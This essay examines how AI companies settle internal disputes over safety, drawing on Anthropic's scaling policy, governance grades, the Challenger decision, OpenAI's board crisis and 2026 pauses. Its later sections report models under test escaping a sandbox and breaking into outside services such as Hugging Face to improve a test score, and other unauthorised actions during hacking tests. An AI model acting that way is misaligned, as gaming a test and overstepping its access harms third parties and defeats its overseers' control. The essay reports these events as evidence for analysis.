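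Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They argue that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies the release won't get the same reaction. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

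Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it was better to announce the change than to break the old policy quietly later. He still calls the change a broken promise that people had relied on, and says it makes future commitments by any AI company harder to trust.

Anthropic's staff seem to have disagreed about what the promise was. Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, telling a critic of the original policy that its conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says Karnofsky had consistently described something weaker. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. People who disagree can sign the same document when it is vague, but they could also do so here, with fairly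 precise wording, because they had different ideas of how easily the company could change it.

### Has the appetite for risk grown?

The revision could mean that Anthropic's leaders now accept more danger, or that they accept the same amount but have changed their forecast of what a pause would achieve. The text is consistent with a change in how the company measures acceptable risk. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models at acceptable levels, an unquantified limit. It now aims for its models to do more good than harm for the world as a whole.

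Suppose rivals create a 1% chance of catastrophe this year, and Anthropic's launch would add 0.1 percentage points. If Anthropic had set a limit of 0.05% for its own models, it would have to wait. If it were trying to minimise the total risk instead, the decision would depend on how waiting affected the rivals' risk. Launching would bring the total to 1.1%, which is safer than waiting if Anthropic's loss of influence would raise the rivals' risk to 1.2%, but not if it would raise it only to 1.05%.

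No test of the model can show which of these forecasts is right. The change therefore shifts the argument from test results, which the researcher knows best, to predictions about competitors, where the chief executive has more influence and a financial interest in one of the answers.

Anthropic made a smaller revision in May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic explained that the main danger was many people getting around a model's restrictions, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This may well be right, but the security lead would have more reason to believe it if the company had reached that view a year before it needed to meet the standard.

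Other companies have moved in the same direction. In December 2025, METR found that nine of 12 frameworks included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. When four rivals loosen their rules within a short time, competition or imitation is a more likely explanation than each one changing its mind independently.

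### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's policy now relies more on arguments than on lists of safeguards. This resembles the safety case, a method from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI issued guidelines for using safety cases in training, where the argument has to show that continuing to train is safe enough.

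A requirement like this could help the researcher by making the product head show that the model is safe, so that she no longer has to prove it is dangerous. The burden of proof shifts only if the company holds the model back when the safety argument fails, and if someone other than the argument's supporters judges it.

Suppose tests clearly show that 50 of 100 models are safe and 10 are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 40. If objectors must prove danger, the company releases 90 models. If supporters must prove safety, it releases 50. But if supporters must write a safety case, and an executive who is keen to launch accepts 35 of the 40 doubtful models, the company releases 85, only five fewer than under the first rule, despite the extra paperwork.

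Anthropic's May 2025 policy shifted the burden of proof by requiring ASL-3 unless the company could show that a model was below the threshold. The current policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument at each threshold, but Anthropic promises to wait for one only in the competitive situations described above. Otherwise, it must publish its reasoning, and it may conclude that a high risk is still worth taking. This gives staff and outsiders a useful explanation to criticise, but Anthropic can launch the model without convincing them.

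The difficulty of adopting safeguards probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic found ASL-3 manageable to adopt, so it could treat models as dangerous when it was unsure whether they were. Doing the same when the safeguard is security against foreign governments might mean stopping for years, and the doubt could last a long time. A company that wants to keep the burden of proof on those who favour launching therefore has to develop practical safeguards before the doubt arises.

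More recently, OpenAI has applied its strictest security safeguards to work involving its Astra models because, it says, they "may have a critical level of cyber capability". It did not require proof that the models have this capability.

The people who write a safety case also choose its evidence. They have good reason to run tests that might reassure a sceptic, but little reason to mention an informal trial in which the model completed a long exercise. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but under its policy the same group of in-house experts does the whole assessment. A company could instead give the same data to someone who doubts the launch, ask them to write the case against it, and send both documents to whoever decides. Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good assessment, and concludes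 that third parties would ideally judge the arguments.

### Grades for governance

The Future of Life Institute's index assesses nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 34-question survey, which included 16 questions about whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area. Three of the four indicators for governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: how open the policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

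| Company | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | C− | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D | F | No |

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey either, and got a D− and two Fs for governance. A grade is harder to interpret when the company didn't answer, because reviewers can't tell whether it has no whistleblowing channel or has one that outsiders never hear about. But answering doesn't guarantee a good grade, since the Chinese company Z.ai answered and got an F.

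The institute's comments are more informative than the letters. The institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An employee deciding whether to speak up would probably give that enforcement more weight than the policy.

The grades are rough. Each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute published only the averages. A C could mean that every expert gave the company a C, or that half gave it a B and half a D. The experts also judged policies and public records, so a company that documents its procedures well can outscore one where people actually listen to objections.

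### Legal duties

Some of these rules now have legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that defines how they assess dangerous capabilities.

The law also protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they tell the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The researcher and the junior tester would probably qualify, but a salesperson who overheard them might not. The law does not protect the staff of a bank with a faulty chatbot, because a catastrophic risk means more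 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to METR, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This lets people debate the levels before a launch depends on them. The code also treats freedom to challenge decisions about serious risks as a sign of a healthy company culture. Signing is voluntary, but companies must still meet the Act's requirements, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

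A company's legal duties and its voluntary promises can be in different documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European laws, and in some cases applies to models used only inside the company. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. So an employee who believes the company has broken its safety policy can't assume it has also broken the law.

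### Observers inside the company

None of these documents shows how a company settled a particular dispute. Anthropic's policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a release, but it doesn't record whether the officer has ever refused, or agreed only after an argument. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers procedure, not outcomes. Reviewers could confirm that the researcher's comments reached the chief executive without asking whether he took them seriously. Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Those reviewers have 30 days to comment on the finished report and may still be reviewing it when the board votes.

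In September 2026, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving a team from an outside organisation such as METR continuing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

Evaluators with this access could notice that a team had shortened or dropped a test, which might not appear in a finished report. If they talked to the testers during the work, they might hear about the alarming trial weeks before the release meeting. They could also ask the researcher, the product head and the chief executive for their estimates before the meeting and compare these with what each person said there, which would help them tell whether people agreed, obeyed or just kept quiet.

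Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic's evaluators rely on the company's invitation unless governments make such access compulsory, as Amodei proposes. He describes their role as verifying, reporting and assessing, which does not include the power to stop a launch. They would also need permission to publish what they learn about disagreements, and staff might speak less freely in front of them. A company could reduce that problem by letting evaluators report how a dispute went without naming the people in it, though colleagues would easily guess who they were if only four people attended the meeting.

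## Cases that ended in override or departure

Company rules name the person who should decide, but few disputes have left a record of what happened when somebody objected. The most complete record concerns a space shuttle, because a presidential commission questioned the participants in 1986 and collected their paperwork. Evidence about AI companies is thinner, consisting of some testimony from a 2026 trial, public posts by people who resigned, and accounts from anonymous staff.

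### The night before Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the launch site would be below freezing the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in each booster against hot gas. The engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. They advised NASA not to launch Challenger unless the rings were at least 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

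The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, reconstructed the telephone conference that followed. Both sides accepted the weather forecast but disagreed about how dangerous the cold was. Soot had leaked past a ring on the 53°F flight but also on a flight at 75°F, so NASA managers doubted that temperature was to blame. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, answered that the leak on the colder flight had been much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

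They also disagreed about a safeguard and about the consequences of waiting. NASA's managers expected a second ring to hold if the first leaked. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected to creating a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said it might ground the shuttle until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice, but he would not launch against it.

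That effectively gave Thiokol a veto. Its managers left the call for a private discussion, in which Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

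Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers failed to prove it, and probably nobody could have. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Evidence of a one in ten chance of losing the crew would be ample reason to wait, but it would not come close to proving that the seals will fail.

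When Thiokol rejoined the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Thiokol had muted its line during the private discussion, so the others on the call did not know that its engineers still objected. The NASA managers on the call treated the matter as settled at their level. Four higher-ranking officials, including the launch director, later told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

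In the formal model of approvals, a second signature adds most when the second reviewer judges independently. Before the Challenger launch, Hardy, a NASA manager, relied on Thiokol to refuse if the boosters were unsafe. Meanwhile Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, began to wonder what he had missed because Hardy and his NASA colleague Mulloy disliked his advice against launching. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". A safety reviewer at an AI company who hears the chief executive's opinion before giving a verdict is in a similar position to Lund.

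### How the leaks became acceptable

Thiokol and NASA had known about the problem with the seals for years. According to the presidential commission, they were slow to see that the joint was faulty, did not fix it once they knew, and eventually tolerated the danger. Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint on the seals for six flights in a row, and the officials who ran the shuttle programme did not know the constraint existed.

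*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) explains how this happened without anyone deciding to be reckless. Engineers at first expected no damage to the seals. When a booster came back damaged, they looked for a local cause, fixed it, ran tests and classified the remaining risk as acceptable. The next few flights were usually fine. When damage returned, the engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted, so the limit on acceptable damage kept rising, although each step looked reasonable. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

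Senior officials were poorly placed to notice because the shuttle had 60 million parts and anyone reviewing a launch depended on briefings from the same group that had accepted the damage.

Vaughan also disagrees with the commission about the managers. She had expected to find misconduct, but NASA's own documents persuaded her that the managers had followed the agency's rules. On the night of the call, NASA managers found errors in charts Thiokol's engineers had prepared in a hurry. All but one of those engineers expected further damage to the seals but not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the call because he thought it was not his place to speak.

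The engineers also had better evidence than they realised. After the accident, two commission investigators, neither an engineer, compared temperature with seal damage across all earlier launches and found a clear relationship. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA had made that comparison before the launch. As in the hidden-profile experiments, the group had enough facts to reach the right answer but did not put them together.

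The two accounts lead to different remedies. Replacing the managers could help if they broke the rules, but if they followed the rules, their successors would probably make the same decision. NASA redesigned the joint, but in 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam insulation damaged a wing. Vaughan joined the investigation, and according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the investigation's report echoed the findings about Challenger. This gives her view some support, since different people had made a similar mistake.

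An AI company could move its limits in the same way. If a model behaves oddly in a test, the team finds a plausible local cause, and the launch goes well, odd behaviour in the next model will look familiar. NASA's engineers could take a returned booster apart and measure the damage, but AI testers often can't tell whether an uneventful release was safe or lucky.

### OpenAI from 2020 to 2026

In the first well-known split at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who had led its research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which became OpenAI's main rival and which they have long presented as the more safety-minded company (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that the group wanted to do more research and less product development. Amodei later said that neither OpenAI's deal with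 Microsoft nor commercial work as such caused the split, and that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive.

There is no public record of OpenAI refusing a particular safeguard that the founders asked for, so it is hard to say what kind of disagreement this was. The effect is clearer. People who might have kept arguing inside one company now ran a competitor, and each company could cite the other as a reason not to slow down.

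In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Witnesses who testified in court in 2026 mostly described a loss of trust, although many outsiders had assumed the dispute was about AI safety.

- Helen Toner, then a director, said that a starting point was an approach from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who confided his concerns, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).
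- Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, as RTÉ reported.
- Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Her account is in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).
- Altman called himself honest, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

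*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* names the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the board's red flags, because Microsoft had offered the model there before a safety board had reviewed it. A dispute about honesty can also affect safety even when nobody disagrees about AI, since a board can't judge timelines or safeguards if it can't rely on what its chief executive reports.

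The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman and used it, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive is limited in practice by its need to keep enough staff to run the company. OpenAI later published the conclusions of a law firm that reviewed the dismissal. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

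The testimony has its own limits, because lawyers chose what the jury heard. The plaintiff was Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI company and accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. In Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk describes himself as the defender of the original safety mission, while Altman testifies that Musk wanted control and profit. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that OpenAI used recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to argue that its leaders had thought huge outside investment was necessary. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jury ruled on Musk's claims but did not decide whether the board had been right in 2023.

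The next dispute was about resources. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI said such systems might arrive within the decade and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his complaint with later resignations. Leike also said his team had struggled to get computing power, and unnamed people told reporters that it never received the share it was promised. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do, and the company said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

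OpenAI's leaders had publicly stated a short timeline, so they and Leike apparently agreed about dates. They still fell out over how much computing power safety work should get that year, and the leaders controlled the budget. At the imagined release meeting, the researcher might likewise win the argument about her six-month estimate and still not get her extra testers.

In February 2026, OpenAI closed another group, the Mission Alignment team, which explained and promoted the company's mission. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, moved the members to other work and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, its chief futurist. There is less sign of a dispute here. Achiam later confirmed in testimony at the Musk trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million. Neither Achiam's staying nor Leike's leaving is enough to show how much was lost when their teams closed.

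When a company closes a team, its members may do the same work elsewhere in the company with more influence on products, or the work may stop because nobody is responsible for it. Outsiders would need to know how many people and how much computing power went to the same problems a year later to tell which happened, and OpenAI has not published those figures. OpenAI does release safety tests of its models, and in February it hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic. Campbell, a witness critical of OpenAI, conceded under questioning by the company's lawyers that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company.

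### Shared alarm at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, people at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

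Two senior colleagues then publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

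Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. His reaction is understandable, since most people who saw a one in ten chance of killing everyone would stop what they were doing. But whether one company should stop also depends on how its stopping would change the risk. Suppose two people both put the risk at 10% if Anthropic continues. One thinks it would rise to 12% if Anthropic dropped out and left the lead to others, and the other thinks it would fall to 9% because the race would slow. The first has a reason to stay, and the second has a reason to leave.

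Coxon and his former colleagues seem to disagree about what would be lost by a delay, which is also the point the chief executive relies on at the imagined meeting. Coxon had no say over Anthropic's pace, so he could argue, comply or leave.

His complaint was also narrower than the headlines implied. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners, and he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of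 OpenAI". His resignation is therefore evidence of one informed person's prediction, not of a manager cancelling a test.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Some critics' claim that AI companies encourage such warnings to make their products sound powerful and raise their own value therefore explains his behaviour poorly. Giving up the money shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right.

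The quickest visible response to the resignation came from politicians. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, according to Lichtenberg. The resignation is much harder to connect with a change in testing or staffing at Anthropic, because the company was already under pressure from that summer's security incidents and from the letter that employees across the industry signed in July.

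### What unnamed staff say about executives

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were accusing their leaders of underrating the danger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that profit would take priority over safety.

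An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and cited a delay in training a recent model.

These complaints seem to contradict Marks, who had written two months earlier that senior people worry most. Executives may worry about extinction in general but hear only late or in summary what a particular model did in last week's tests, as NASA's senior officials did with technical warnings in 1986. Employees may also take a launch date as proof that an executive isn't worried, when the executive is worried mainly about a rival. Or the sources may be unrepresentative. Readers can't tell how many people complained or what jobs they held, and staff who think their leaders have the balance right have little reason to call a journalist.

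According to the same article, some people at both companies proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use as a safeguard, and Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Holding a model back would prevent most misuse by customers, but not theft or a loss of control inside the company. Internal use could also weaken dissent, because colleagues may simply start using a model without ever meeting to discuss it, whereas a public launch sets a date by which someone must hear the researcher's objection.

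### Who stays

A resignation publicises dissent, but it also removes the dissenter from the company. In the formal models, people sort themselves into companies by belief, and one OpenAI employee has described something similar in an online discussion. The employee said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who join and care a great deal often find the work stressful and leave. According to the employee, most left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. The employee could think of only one person OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and called the circumstances complicated.

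The employee also said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and that newcomers from other technology companies brought those companies' habits with them. Growth may matter more than resignations. Suppose a company starts with 100 staff, 40 of whom are seriously worried about AI, and 10% of its new hires are too. Each year, 5% of the staff who aren't seriously worried leave.

| | Worried staff after one year | After two years |
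|---|---|---|
| Company doubles yearly, and 5% of worried staff leave each year | 24% | 17% |
| Company doubles yearly, and 20% of worried staff leave each year | 22% | 14% |
| Company stays the same size, and 20% of worried staff leave each year | 33% | 27% |

In this example, fast hiring alone cuts the share of worried employees from 40% to 17% in two years, and quadrupling their departures lowers it only a little more. A company that wanted to keep its early culture would have to look at whom it hires as well as whom it loses. But departures can matter more than these percentages suggest, because the people who leave may have run a safety team or remember what the company promised, and an equally worried recruit can't replace that experience and knowledge.

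The same employee offered a rival explanation: most staff hold no strong view, see their work as just a job, and care about their pay, colleagues and families. If so, nobody needs to suppress arguments about extinction, because few people would start one. This fits Coxon's description of OpenAI, although he was describing thousands of people from his own experience.

Another participant objected that OpenAI had not started out like an ordinary company. Selection would produce a workforce without strong views if people who hold them stay away or leave. The two explanations are compatible, and a company could measure how much each contributes by asking recruits about AI risk when they join and again each year. If the worried recruits leave sooner than others hired at the same time, departures are filtering them out. If they stay but report less concern over time, the job is changing their views,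 or at least what they are willing to report.

A third group may be worried but stay on principle, because they think their company will use its influence better than whichever company would replace it. One contributor to the discussion thought this could be sensible, but was troubled that staff at so many different companies believe this about their own company, which can't be true of all of them.

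A colleague's resignation can discourage or encourage dissent among those who remain. Staff who conclude that objecting changes nothing will keep quiet, as Morrison and Milliken describe. But Coxon's departure prompted two team leaders to say in public what, by his account, they had already been saying in private. Their seniority probably made this easier. A junior tester who saw Hubinger criticise the company and keep his job might still doubt that they could safely do the same.

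### Which disputes become public

Public attention is a poor guide to how serious a dispute was. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, though Leike and Sharma had voiced similar fears. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres by September, and to repetition, which can make people take a claim more seriously whether it is true or false.

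Successful objections attract far less attention. If the researcher gets her six weeks of tests, she has nothing to announce, and the company may not want to publicize that its model needed them. Suppose that in one year 100 objections succeed and four end in resignation, and that the public hears about one in fifty of the successes and half of the resignations. People would hear of two successes and two resignations and conclude that objecting fails half the time, when it succeeds 96% of the time.

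Nobody knows how many internal disagreements end in override or departure, and the public record is biased in more than one direction. Many people who lose an argument stay, comply and never mention it outside the company. Others never raise their objection, which leaves no record for a journalist or a court to find.

Challenger, too, is a case selected for its bad outcome. Investigators questioned everyone on the call because seven people had died. If the seals had held, the call would have been one more argument before a successful launch, and the next time an engineer asked for a temperature limit, Mulloy could have cited 25 flights without one.

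## Cases in which companies slowed down or held back

In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they had withheld a model or postponed training. They might have acted because of an accident, a crossed capability threshold, a leader's change of mind, or pressure from staff or outsiders. Companies choose which reasons to publish and rarely say that an employee persuaded them to hold back, so the order of events is a useful check on their explanations. The dates up to July follow Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and the later ones come mostly from the companies' statements.

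| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release | The model's hacking ability |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause | AI may soon be able to build its own successors |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that models under test broke into other companies' systems | – |
| 28 July | Employees of several companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* | No company or country wants to slow down alone |
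| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on a model called Astra | It cannot rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability |
| 14 August | Anthropic says it does not need to pause its most capable models | Its safeguards are enough |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in one kind of training | Safeguards must stay ahead of the models |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress | AI is speeding up its own development, and July's breach was a warning |
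| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment |

### Restricting Mythos

Anthropic's model Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in common software that people had overlooked for almost twenty years. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

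Anthropic adopted the restriction because of what the model could do, more than three months before OpenAI disclosed its breach. No threshold in Anthropic's policy required it, since the company had dropped cyberattacks from the policy in February. The restriction was also fairly easy to adopt, because Anthropic had a clear test result and a safeguard it could use at once, and it did not have to stop any research.

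Anthropic's own staff kept using Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that outsiders could not tell what Anthropic meant by its apparent claim that the model had quadrupled their productivity. Even if the true gain was much smaller, Anthropic was withholding a product from customers while using it to develop the next one faster. On 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

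The government also held some models back. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those delays are weak evidence of how either company settled its internal disagreements.

### The breach and OpenAI's pause

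The models in the July incident escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into several services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to get a better score on a test. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

One of the models in the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI shut it down, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research tasks in which they could run code or use internet tools, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, so it extended monitoring to all training and testing with tools for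 models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved.

Under the new procedure, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The engineers at Thiokol, by contrast, had to prove that a launch was dangerous. Pausing by default may matter more than any written appeal to caution, because nobody has to win an argument before the work stops.

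People in the near-miss experiments judged a lucky escape much as they judged a success. OpenAI's leaders took this security breach more seriously, perhaps because it had harmed another company, which had reported it to law enforcement. Axios reported that Altman called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

In August, OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the breach. The company's framework rates hacking ability as Critical if, for example, a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was pausing any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, the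 company disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

OpenAI cited both the breach and the Astra results as reasons for the pause, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The dates partly contradict this, since the first restrictions came straight after the breach, before OpenAI had classified Astra. The Critical threshold did matter, because the framework already required safeguards during development at that level. OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra within a day of deciding that the level might apply.

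The two explanations are hard to separate. In July, some outside experts thought the breach itself might have crossed the Critical threshold, but Nolan reports that OpenAI had not confirmed this. A threshold takes effect only when someone declares that a model may have crossed it. Staff who had just seen models break into another company were probably more willing to declare this about Astra.

Anthropic reached the opposite decision that month, concluding in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. It did so even though its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6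 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

An incident alone was therefore not enough to make a company pause. OpenAI's breach was more serious, and its framework had a threshold for hacking, which Anthropic's policy lacked. Two companies are too few to determine how much each difference contributed.

Staff may have influenced OpenAI as well. Several senior people who had worked on safety left around this time, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, argued more researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman was judging from outside the company, and the departures alone don't show why people left.

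OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and said the security work had delayed frontier research. The company postponed Astra but has since released Astra models to the public. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and the network had no active defenders, but the result supports OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as potentially Critical before it had proof.

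### Asking for the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The letter asks only that the US government "support an international effort" to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" progress in "automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the work of building AI. It says that society may need the option of taking more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

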